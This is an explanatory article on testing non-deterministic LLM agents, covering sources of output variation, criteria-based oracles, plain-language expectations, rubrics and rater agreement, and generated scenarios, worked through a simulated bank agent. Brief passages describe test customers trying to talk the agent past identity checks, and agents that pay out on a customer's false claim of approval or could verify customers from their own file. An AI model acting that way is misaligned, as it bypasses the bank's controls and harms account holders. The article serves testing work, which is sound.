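# Testing non-deterministic LLM applications and agents: plain-language expectations, generated adversarial scenarios and simulated conversations

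## Why comparing output with one expected answer fails

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers usually give the model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that it receives before anything the user types. They often also give it tools, which are functions in ordinary code that do things like look up a customer, change a record or send an email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured piece of text with the function's name and arguments. The surrounding code then runs the function and returns the result as more text. An agent is an LLM with instructions and tools that acts over several steps before writing a final reply. Testers call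 the whole application the system under test: the model, prompt, tools, any search over company documents, and the code that connects them.

Programmers test ordinary code by choosing an input x, working out the correct output y, and asserting that f(x) = y for the function f. For example, a function might count how many of four details given by a bank customer match the details on file. If the customer gives only a correct date of birth and a wrong phone number, the function should return 1, and any other result means the code is broken. This test works because the function returns the same value every time, 1 is the only correct value, and a handful of inputs (no matches, one, two, all four, an empty field) covers nearly every case. None of these conditions holds for an agent. People often call the resulting problems "non-determinism", but that word describes only some of them.

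### The bank agent

A customer-service agent at a bank makes the trouble concrete. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a simulated one for a fictional bank, with 698 documents on products and internal procedures for the agent to search, and tools that change a database of accounts. Two of the bank's rules, which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, use to illustrate a method of generating tests, are enough to work with:

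- The agent may change a customer's account only after the customer correctly gives two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address.
- The agent may raise the daily ATM limit on a debit card only once in 24 hours.

A customer who asks for a higher limit and correctly gives a date of birth and a phone number should get it, unless the limit has already gone up in the past day. If the customer gives only a date of birth, the agent should ask for another detail and leave the limit unchanged until the customer provides it.

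Suppose a tester writes the date-of-birth case as an assertion. The input x is a message asking for an $800 limit and giving a correct date of birth. The stored answer y is a sentence a colleague approved: "Happy to help. Could you also confirm your phone number?"

### Three problems under one name

An agent may well word its answer differently tomorrow. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and ran at the usual default level of randomness. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so any variation came from the models. The order of tool calls was fairly consistent, with an average similarity across runs of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences. The arguments inside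 the calls were less consistent, at 0.69. The final texts matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases, even where the tool sequences were identical. Yet 77.1% of the runs were correct by Yagubyan's rubric. A test that compared each output with the text of one correct run would have rejected the great majority of the other correct runs.

Agents can vary in their actions as well as their wording. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, a 2026 study, describes agents that make different plans, choose different tools, take steps in a different order or retry differently, even when given identical instructions, tools and data.

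Even if the agent always gave the same reply to the same message, a test that compares its reply with a stored answer could fail when nothing was wrong. The test would pass until someone edited the prompt and the new version asked for an email address instead of the phone number. Many different replies are acceptable here, as they would be from a human clerk. Software testers call whatever decides whether an output is correct an oracle. A stored answer is the simplest kind, but a rule in code, the final state of a database, a person or another model can also serve. The difficulty of finding a good oracle is called the oracle problem. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, consider it especially acute for agents, where correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued".

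A looser comparison converts both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and passes any reply close enough to the stored one. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the possible replacements for exact matching and notes that the threshold is hard to choose. In the bank example, "I have raised your limit to $800" and "I have not raised your limit to $800" differ by one word. A correct reply in new wording can easily be further from the stored answer than a wrong reply in familiar wording, and then no threshold separates them. The text can also read exactly as it should even though the agent has already called the tool that raises the limit. Yagubyan likens assertions on an agent's text to software tests that check log messages instead of return values.

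Yagubyan recommends asserting on the tool calls, mainly on which tools the agent used and in what order, because variation in the arguments did not predict failure (correlation 0.12, not statistically significant). That is reasonable where the arguments are search phrases and date formats. It is not enough for a bank, where one argument is the new limit and a test has to distinguish $800 from $8,000.

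The tester must also choose the input x. If we ignore wording, each of the four details can be missing, correct or wrong, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, of which 33 contain at least two correct details. The limit either has or has not gone up in the past 24 hours, so there are 162 cases, and the agent may raise the limit in 33 of them. A tester could enumerate those cases. But customers spread their details over several messages, mistype a digit and correct it, ask about something else in between, or insist that somebody verified them ten minutes ago. The agent's behaviour depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so the real input is the conversation history, and a tester cannot list every possible history.

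Some failures can't be seen in any single message, only in the conversation as a whole. When Shi and colleagues sorted the failed conversations in their simulated bank, about 4% involved agents that took a customer's statement at face value. In one task, the agent files a dispute and the system reports that it is under review. The customer later claims that the bank has approved everything and asks for the money, and many agents pay without checking. This failure would also be hard to catch with a fixed script, because what the customer types next depends on the agent's last reply.

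Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Because outputs vary, a test has to be run several times. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an atomic oracle, which judges one run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts of several. It proposes passing a strict requirement, such as the identity rule, only if no run violates it, and a soft one, such as politeness, if most runs meet it. Repeating a test doesn't fix a badly chosen oracle, so when many answers are acceptable, the oracle should check criteria instead of comparing the output with stored text. Testers also need a principled way to choose which conversations to run, since even a good oracle can't detect failures in conversations that nobody tried.

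### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is sampling, and it is deliberate. The model computes a score zᵢ for each candidate token i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. The number T is the temperature. Suppose that at some point in the bank agent's reply only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and at T = 0.5 they become about 0.988 and 0.012. As T approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature zero" is the usual name for picking the most likely token at each step, also known as greedy decoding. Small chances of disagreement add up over a reply. If two runs that have matched so far agree on the next token 97% of the time, they will agree on a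 whole 100-token reply about once in twenty attempts.

Sampling makes text less repetitive. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that it also helps with reasoning problems, where a model that samples several lines of argument and takes a vote often does better than one that follows a single line. Testers cannot always switch sampling off, either. According to *AgentRobustBench*, a 2026 benchmark paper, the reasoning model GPT-5.4 does not accept an arbitrary temperature.

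The same prompt can get different replies even at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness. This happens because computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions affects the total. The standard account of the consequences is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. In its example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1.

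The order of the additions changes from one run to the next because the batch size changes, according to He and colleagues. They reject the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gives the same bits every time, and the computation that produces a token typically contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. But a server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as one batch, so the batch size depends on other customers' traffic. The low-level GPU programs, or kernels, split up their long sums differently for batches of different sizes. A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others share its batch, and the usual kernels are not. Adding in a different order changes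 the rounding. This usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can swap them, and the replies differ from that token on.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab asked one large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The result was 80 distinct texts, the commonest of which occurred 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels in place, all 1,000 replies came out the same. (Both birthplaces are right, incidentally. An exact-match test would have failed eight true statements at that token alone.)

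Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how such differences affect test scores. Their paper, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 hardware set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these set-ups, and the length of its replies varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps far more digits, both variations disappeared on that test. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the same model's replies diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

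The 9-point figure comes from a competition with only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the larger set, the same model's accuracy moved by about 1 point. Reasoning models are affected more than others because they write thousands of tokens before answering, and a near-tie between tokens at any point can change everything after it. In one example from the paper, the tokens "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one set-up and 46.64% and 46.65% in another. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters, but the Feynman experiment shows the same kind of divergence in a model with 235 billion. If a score on a small test set changes slightly after a tester edits a prompt, the cause may be a different machine rather than the new prompt.

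The model can also change, because providers may put a new version behind an old name without telling anyone. Joshi and colleagues list this as a source of variation. They note that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies an identifier, the system fingerprint, to help track such changes. A test suite that passed in March can fail in April even though nobody at the bank has changed any code.

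Tools and data change too, and when they do, the correct answer can change along with the output. An agent that should grant the request for a higher ATM limit in the morning should refuse it in the afternoon if it already granted one at noon. In one of the tasks that Shi and colleagues publish, the right account to recommend depends on which promotions are running on the simulated date, 14 November 2025. The October promotions, which favoured other accounts, had ended two days earlier. Running a test can also change the correct answer. A test that successfully raises the limit alters the database, so the same test a minute later should end in a refusal unless the tester restores the original records first.

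### Would deterministic inference solve it?

Engineers have largely fixed the variation that comes from rounding, though the fix slows inference. In the first version from Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds on an ordinary server took 42 in deterministic mode, after some tuning. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports tests of a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs in one subtest, while the deterministic mode produced one in every subtest. A system called LLM-42 enforces determinism only for the requests that need it, so the slowdown is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such work that bit-exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem.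 Batch-invariant kernels still tie the result to one family of GPUs, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a method that removes this dependence.

Deterministic output is useful when a tester can get it, because an engineer can replay a failed conversation exactly and attribute any difference between two versions of a prompt to the prompt itself. Many testers can't get it, since they reach the model through a provider's interface and the provider decides how the servers run. Even when it is available, determinism guarantees only that the same conversation produces the same behaviour, not that the behaviour is right. If a bank's agent wrongly raises a customer's limit after checking only a date of birth, it will do so every time that exact conversation occurs.

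And that exact conversation rarely happens twice. Customers phrase things in their own way, and a deterministic run of one phrasing is little evidence of how the application will handle another. The effect of rewording depends heavily on the model and the task. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) reports a very small model, with one billion parameters, whose score on one task fell from 0.913 to 0.551 after a neutral rewording of the prompt, with the same decoding settings. Stronger models do better. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), most leading models lost little accuracy to natural rewording on τ-bench, the family of simulated customer-service tasks from which the bank descends, but several dropped sharply on GAIA, a benchmark on which agents search the web for answers. The paper's explanation is that a customer-service agent has only a narrow set of valid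 tool calls, which limits how far a slight misreading can change what it does.

By that reasoning, the bank agent is on the safer side. But even if the average barely changes, one phrasing in a hundred could still get the agent to raise a limit without a second detail, and a tester checking a security rule is looking for that phrasing.

Joshi and colleagues go much further, arguing that pursuing bitwise determinism (identical output every time) does harm. They distinguish it from distributional reproducibility (the same outcomes at the same rates) and semantic stability (the same meaning and outcome even when the words differ). In their experiments, models that look perfectly reliable in a single deterministic run fail substantially more often when the prompts are paraphrased, and rare dangerous outputs appear only when the tester draws many samples. This is a good argument against judging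 a system by one greedy run per prompt, but a weaker one against reproducible arithmetic, because batch-invariant kernels remove only the variation caused by other people's traffic and still let the tester sample at any temperature. The three categories are useful regardless. The bank needs semantic stability around correct behaviour, so that the agent never changes the account without a second detail, however the customer phrases the request or the agent words its reply.

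### What conventional tests still do well

Assertions of the form f(x) = y are still useful, because most of an LLM application is ordinary code. Ma and colleagues divide an application into three layers, which is a sensible way to decide where assertions belong. The system shell is the code around the model: interfaces, input and output processing, the functions behind the tools, retries and timeouts. Prompt orchestration assembles the model's input from instructions, retrieved documents and the conversation so far. The inference core is the model itself and its decoding settings. Behaviour becomes less predictable, and testing more expensive, from the shell to the inference core.

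In the bank's shell, assertions are still the best tests. The parser that reads dates of birth should turn "3 March 1984" into the same value each time. The schema of the limit-raising tool should reject a negative amount or a missing card number, and the permissions should stop the agent from opening another customer's account whatever arguments it supplies. The 24-hour rule can also go in the shell. If the tool itself looks up the time of the last increase and refuses a second one too soon, a programmer can test it with a request at 23 hours 59 minutes and another at 24 hours 1 minute, and nothing a customer says can bypass it. Moving a rule from the prompt into code makes it easy to test, and is probably the improvement that takes the least work.

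It doesn't work equally well for every rule. Code can count how many details match the record, but the agent decides which details to pass to that code, and an agent that can read the customer's file could copy the phone number from there instead of waiting for the customer to give it. In the sample tasks of Shi and colleagues, the expected actions begin with the agent making a call that logs the verification. That log entry is evidence that the agent treated the customer as verified, but someone or something has to read the conversation to establish whether the customer actually supplied two correct details. Similarly, a tool can refuse the second increase of the day, and the agent can still tell the customer that the new limit is in force.

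The orchestration layer needs both plain assertions and checks of meaning. Plain assertions can confirm that the assembled prompt contains the identity rule and that the software keeps the customer's verified details when it shortens a long conversation. Exact comparison can't determine whether the retrieved documents and the shortened history still give the model what it needs, because that depends on their meaning. Ma and colleagues call for probabilistic evaluation of the core.

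They also warn about faults that cross layers, such as a formatting error in the shell that produces a faulty prompt and leads the model to respond incorrectly. If the bank's code swaps day and month before the agent sees the record, the agent will turn away customers who gave the right date of birth. From outside, this looks like a fault in the model, but a one-line test of the date parser would have found it. It therefore makes sense to run the conventional tests first. They are fast and inexpensive to run, and a failed conversation is much easier to interpret once the parser and the tools have passed them.

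The rest of the testing covers behaviour that appears only in conversation. The tester writes in plain language what the agent must and must not do, and under which conditions, then generates scenarios from those expectations. The scenarios include ordinary requests, requests that fall just inside or just outside a rule, and attempts to persuade the agent to break the rule. A second language model plays the customer in each scenario. Code, people or another model grade the transcripts and the final state of the records over repeated runs, and someone must then decide whether the agent is fit to release.

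## Writing expected behaviour in plain language

An expectation is a plain-language statement of what the system must or must not do under a stated condition. Most organisations already have the material for expectations in policy documents, the agent's system prompt and what experienced staff know, but it is seldom in a form that a grader can apply. At the bank, a manager might ask the tester to check that the agent "verifies customers properly". Two people could agree on everything that happened in a transcript and still disagree about whether the agent had done that.

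### From a vague instruction to criteria

The manager's phrase leaves open which details count, how many the customer must give, and what the agent may do in the meantime. The bank's written rule settles most of this, and an expectation based on it has four parts:

- Condition: a customer asks the agent to change their account.
- Behaviour: the agent makes the change only after the customer has correctly given two of the four details (date of birth, email, phone number, address). Until then it changes nothing and asks for another detail.
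- Evidence: the customer's messages, the record on file, the order of the tool calls and the final contents of the database.
- Source: the bank's identity procedure, with its version and the person who has authority to amend it.

Requiring testers to name the evidence for each expectation rules out those that can't be checked against a transcript, such as "the agent takes fraud seriously". If testers also have to name the source, they won't fail the agent for breaking a rule the bank never made.

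The tester then divides the expectation into criteria, which a grader can mark one at a time as met or not met. The agent fails if either of these happened:

- It called a tool that changes the account before the customer's own messages contained two details matching the record.
- It logged the customer as verified when fewer than two details matched.

It succeeds if it did whichever of these applies:

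- The customer gave two matching details and no other rule stood in the way, so the agent made the requested change.
- The customer gave fewer than two, so the agent asked for another.

Both lists are necessary because an agent could obey the identity rule by refusing every customer, or fulfil every legitimate request by granting all requests.

All this assumes that the agent can find out whether a detail matches. Song (2026) warns against treating missing evidence as a verified negative in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for specifying agents in companies. Song classifies each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty (the search worked and found nothing), in error (the search failed) or stale. If the bank's log of past limit increases fails to load, an agent that sees no entries may conclude there were none and raise the limit a second time. The expectation should therefore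 also cover the failed lookup, and the bank has to choose which response it wants, because a grader can't guess. Song distinguishes three: abstaining (withholding the action and naming what is missing), escalating (passing the decision to a person) and clarifying (asking the customer what they meant).

### Finding the rules in a document, a prompt or an expert

One rule is easy to work through by hand, but a long policy needs a procedure. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which language models extract rules from regulations and company standards. A person can follow much the same steps, first dividing the document into paragraphs and looking for the words that mark duties, prohibitions and exceptions. They then write each duty as a separate rule, with its conditions, its exceptions and its exact place in the document, and merge the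 duplicates. Finally, they decide whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail check and where the evidence would be. The pipeline worked best on whole paragraphs because single sentences left out nearby qualifiers.

The share of a document that remains after the last step varies widely. Datla and colleagues' pipeline tagged 86% of the rules from the US health-privacy regulation as testable, but only 33% of those from the EU AI Act articles they used. The pipeline repeatedly made mistakes that people also make: it dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, missed conditions stated in other paragraphs, and confused "may", "should" and "shall". For example, if the tester drops the word "correctly" from the bank's rule, any two details would satisfy it, even wrong ones.

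Knowing what kinds of rule to look for can also help people notice missing ones. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, sorts rules into preconditions, automatic actions, confirmations, prohibitions, disclosures, constraints and selections. It also splits compound clauses until each rule has one condition and one remedy. The bank's identity rule is a precondition and its 24-hour rule is a constraint. Someone who has found only those two might ask whether the agent must disclose anything, or confirm the new amount, before it raises a limit.

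The system prompt is a convenient source of expectations because it already contains instructions for the agent. Microsoft's AgentPex tool extracts the rules from an agent's prompt and checks records of its behaviour against them. But expectations taken only from the prompt test only whether the agent obeys it. If the engineer who wrote the prompt typed "one of four details", an agent that follows it will pass while breaking the bank's policy.

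Experts can supply requirements that the documents leave out. *PolicyBank* (2026) studies the gap between a policy as written and what the organisation requires. For example, an agent may read a list as complete when the policy's owners meant it as a few examples. Showing experts a transcript and asking what they would have done is more likely to reveal these unwritten requirements than asking for rules in the abstract, which tends to produce more of the written policy.

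### One criterion or several, pass/fail or a scale

A criterion that bundles several requirements can distort a score. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested this on a benchmark of 525 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They split each "all of the following" or "at least one of the following" criterion into separate items, divided its points among them, and had the same model regrade the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by about 19 points. The ranking of the six models tested stayed the same. Bundling therefore matters more to a tester who needs to know whether a score meets a threshold than to one choosing between models.

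Splitting isn't always right, though. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be what the physician intended. The bank does intend "two of four", so four criteria, one per detail, would give an agent half marks for a correct check. It makes sense to split where the agent can get one thing right and another wrong, as with asking for a second detail and logging the verification.

Adding up weighted criteria can also hide a serious failure. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics (sets of weighted criteria) written by human experts. On average, a response could fail an essential criterion and keep as much as 95% of its score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where weight could be compared with importance, the less important criteria tended to have larger weights. A language model playing five expert personas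 judged importance, so the count of 10 is only suggestive. But in any long rubric that adds up points, a single failure takes little off the score. A prohibition such as the identity rule should therefore be left out of the total, and breaking it should fail the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also keeps safety violations out of its overall score, because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

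The evidence on whether pass/fail works better than a scale is mixed. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), moving from three levels to two raised the agreement between model graders and people from about 0.55 to between 0.72 and 0.76, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Some of that gain is automatic, because two options leave fewer ways to disagree. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, of the three scales it compared, people and models agreed best on 0 to 5. Its tasks included rating how similar two sentences are and how toxic a text is, which are matters of degree. In the same paper, panels of models were about as consistent as people on similarity (0.97 against 0.98) but much less consistent on the quality of summaries (0.57 against 0.93).

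The bank's identity criteria should be pass/fail, because a customer is either verified or not, while a scale may suit the agent's tone. Song adds a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases where the grader cannot reach a conclusion. For the bank, this is more useful than a middle mark. An indeterminate verdict counts as a failure for safety rules, while for quality rules the tester leaves it out of the score and reports it separately.

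The tester must also decide how widely each criterion applies. "The limit is now $800" applies to one scenario, while the identity rule applies to every conversation, because an agent might change an address even while answering a question about fees. Song separates general rules from scenario-specific criteria by giving the rules permanent identifiers. Each scenario lists the rules it tests, so an automatic check can find any rule that no scenario covers. Conversations in which a rule never came into play are best counted separately. If 90 out of 100 customers only ask about opening hours, a 95% pass rate on the identity rule could mean that the agent broke it in half of the 10 conversations where it applied.

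### Plain language or formal logic

Exact rules are good candidates for code. In formal logic, the bank's rule could read

¬change **W** verified

where ¬ means "not" and **W** ("weak until") means that the part on the left must hold until the part on the right becomes true, if it ever does. So no change may happen before verification. This is a formula of temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and a program can check it against a list of tool calls with the same result every time. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses such formulas to monitor agents as they run. An event such as a refund request creates an obligation, and the monitor then tracks whether the agent meets it.

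The drawback is that formulas take expertise to write and read. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), people express safety requirements in natural language, but using any formal language correctly takes an expert. Language models can translate between the two, but the survey concludes that a gap in meaning remains. A lawyer at the bank can spot a mistake in the English rule but probably not in the formula. The formula also doesn't define "verified", so a reader still has to decide from the conversation what counts as verified.

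Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, offer a more general account of when each kind of language is worth using. They measure a task's specificity, σ, as the information about the intended output that the description must pin down. If any output will do, σ is zero. If only one exact output will do, it equals H(Y), the full information content of the output. A description in natural language needs at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the overhead of using a general-purpose language in a narrow domain. A formal specification takes H(Y) + R bits however loose the task is, where R is the formal language's own redundancy. Formal language is therefore shorter whenever

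σ + Δ > H(Y) + R

The theorem concerns instructions for producing something, such as an image or a program, so it applies to grading only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable. Plain English suits an expectation like "Greet the customer politely", because many different replies satisfy it and a formal definition of politeness would be enormous and still wrong. A rule like "At most one increase in 24 hours" is better written formally, because it leaves almost nothing open and English only adds ways to misread it.

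Wagner and colleagues conclude in favour of hybrids, and most of the practical methods are hybrids. The English expectation remains the text that the bank's lawyers approve, and engineers turn its exact parts into code that refers back to it. The developers whom Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed for *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) divided the work similarly. They used code for formats, counts and required phrases, and a model for anything "fuzzy".

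Automatic translation into code still needs checking. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) translates written access rules into executable policy code and generates tests for that code. Of 371 policies, 98.9% passed their negative tests but only 82.2% passed their positive ones.

Recent work on behavioural contracts adapts the long tradition of formal program specification to agents. In Bertrand Meyer's Design by Contract, a component has preconditions, postconditions and invariants (conditions that must always hold). Bhardwaj's framework, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) builds on, adds recovery steps, separates hard invariants from soft ones, and replaces "always satisfied" with a probabilistic standard. Song's version is closer to a document for business staff, with a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single correct result, and limits on time and cost. Song illustrates the method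 with two case studies but no controlled experiment, so it is still unclear whether teams that write such contracts ship better agents.

### Tools that start from plain language

Behaviour-driven development, an approach to building ordinary software, already expressed requirements in sentences that business staff could write and programmers could automate. These sentences usually follow a "Given, When, Then" format, such as "Given a customer who has supplied only a correct date of birth, when they ask for an $800 limit, then the agent asks for another detail and the limit does not change." Traditionally, a programmer connected each sentence to code by hand. Newer tools generate the tests automatically and often grade the results as well.

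In an example from the documentation for Rhesis, an open-source platform, a user enters one sentence requesting tests of a medical chatbot "that must never provide diagnosis" and sets the number of tests to 100. The software returns prompts labelled by behaviour, category and topic. It can also run such tests against the application and evaluate the results. The package page also describes Penelope, an agent that conducts multi-turn conversations, and release notes from Rhesis (2025) list generated multi-turn tests and a metric for whether a conversation reached its goal.

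The vendor of Rhesis claims that thousands of generated scenarios give "comprehensive coverage", but the number of scenarios does not establish how many of the application's rules they test. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy that reviews tools in its Technology Radar, rated Rhesis "Assess" in April. It considers the platform useful for teams that have outgrown simple prompt checks, and practical for bringing product, domain and engineering staff into the same testing process. It also lists drawbacks common to such tools: the cost of evaluation, the limits of model judges, and the need for well-defined requirements before the platform is useful.

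In the chatbot example, somebody must decide whether "that sounds like flu, but see a doctor" is a diagnosis. Until then, none of the 100 tests that provoke such a reply has a right answer. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* announced ASSERT, an open-source framework that also converts plain-language requirements into executable evaluations, and the same applies to it. Dobslaw and colleagues found in 2025 that three popular testing tools had no standard way to separate a broad goal, such as safety, from the specific properties that would show whether a system meets it, so testers may have to do this themselves before using a tool.

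### How expectations go wrong

Ambiguity becomes apparent when two people grade the same transcript differently. Even the bank's rule, which looks precise, is ambiguous. On one reading, a customer who tries three wrong phone numbers before the right one has correctly given a phone number, and so has a customer who repeats the number after the agent reads it out.

If a policy is ambiguous but the test accepts only one reading, an agent can fail for following another reasonable one. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the policies behind two sets of simulated customer-service tasks and found that gaps in the airline policy affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. One clause mentions compensation after "changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents took the change as a precondition and withheld the compensation, but the stored answer was to pay it. Three models made 24 attempts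 at two such tasks and succeeded once. GPT-5 scored 32% on the seven affected tasks and 65% on the rest, though the difference for the other two models was only about 5 points. The sample is small, and whether a reading is defensible is partly Cao's judgement. In the retail tasks, the policy's two gaps did no harm because the tools blocked the disputed actions, which is another argument for putting exact rules into code.

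Rules can also conflict, or combine in ways nobody foresaw. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, after which the flight is arguably changeable. The benchmark's maintainers later decided this task by task, permitting the workaround in one and refusing it in another. One more sentence in the policy would have settled both. If the bank also told its agent to block a stolen card at once, two rules would conflict when a caller reported a theft but could give only a date of birth. The bank, rather than the tester, would have to decide which rule prevails.

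Missing categories are harder to notice because they don't show up in the scores. The usual sign is a transcript that meets every criterion but that an experienced reader still dislikes. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for missing criteria, and in 89% of the medical conversations a majority of the models reported at least one. The figure is rough because the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, but physicians wrote these rubrics and evidently still left things out.

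Criteria also change as people read outputs. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners build checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any answer containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading was also how they discovered their criteria. One said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

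Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the matter, since the criteria depended on the outputs people happened to see. Later work supports the basic observation. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions and kept disagreeing even after the researchers simplified the task. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats drift as normal and presents a tool, Attune, that derives scoring rules from examples instead of asking for them in advance.

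Criteria drift when reviewers learn something new, but also when they become more lenient. A reviewer who notices that the agent reads phone numbers aloud, and adds a criterion against it, has found a gap to take to the policy's owner. But a reviewer who starts to accept one detail because the agent is otherwise helpful has changed the bank's policy without authority. New versions of an expectation should therefore go back to whoever owns its source. After each change, someone must regrade the earlier transcripts, or the old and new results will not be comparable.

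### Reviewing the expectations and measuring agreement

Cao checks each clause of a policy for its scope, its boundaries, its combination with other clauses and its unstated assumptions. With the other faults above, that gives a short checklist:

- Does the expectation state its condition, behaviour, evidence and source?
- Does it cover the exact boundary, such as an increase 24 hours ago to the minute or an attempt that failed?
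- Can another rule apply at the same time, or can two permitted steps produce a forbidden result?
- Does it rely on a word that nobody has defined, such as "verified" or "recent"?
- Could the agent do half of what a criterion asks?
- Could an agent pass by refusing everything?
- What should happen when a lookup fails?

The next test is to have two people apply the criteria, before any model does. Both should grade the same 50 or so transcripts independently, one criterion at a time. Suppose that on the first failure criterion they agree that 40 transcripts pass and 4 fail, and that each reader alone fails another 3. They agree on 44 of 50, or 88%, which sounds reassuring. But each passes 86% of transcripts, so two people passing that share at random would agree 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

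κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50

A kappa of 0 means the readers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. At least one reader failed ten of the transcripts, but both readers failed only four of those, which is poor agreement for a security rule. The sample should include plenty of suspected failures, because kappa is unstable when there are only a few.

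Datla and colleagues aligned their raters on 30 practice items, had two people label everything independently, and sent disagreements to a senior reviewer. They also included items with known answers (5% of the work) to catch drift. Kappa was 0.83 for whether a passage contained a rule and 0.64 for the hazard it addressed. Criteria that sound objective can still have low agreement. When *Autorubric* (2026) compared two passes of labels on 50 conversations, response length had the lowest agreement, at 0.51, because the criterion was whether a reply was "too brief" or "just right", a judgement that a word limit would have made unnecessary.

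The disagreements are more useful than the coefficient. If one reader overlooked a message, the criterion may be fine. If both readers saw the same message but interpreted the criterion differently, the tester should rewrite it. If the policy does not settle the case, the policy's owner must decide it. If two informed people still disagree about a criterion, a model should not grade against it yet, because nobody could say which of the model's verdicts were wrong.

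## Generating test scenarios from the rules an agent must follow

Testing an expectation requires scenarios, each with a starting state for the records, a customer with a goal, and criteria for success. The bank's two rules give 162 combinations of details and limit history, even before counting the different ways customers phrase things, so most teams have a language model write the scenarios. Pasting the policy into a prompt and asking for 200 test cases will produce many near-copies and some cases with the wrong expected behaviour.

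### What goes wrong with a request for many test cases

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured repetition in generated exam questions. They asked a small OpenAI model for 200 batches of five questions, clearing the conversation after each batch. The first 30 batches were varied, but by batch 50 the same question structures were recurring, and 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. For packaging ideas, the figure was only 4%. A model that starts each batch with an empty conversation has no record of what it has already written, so it keeps producing its most probable ideas.

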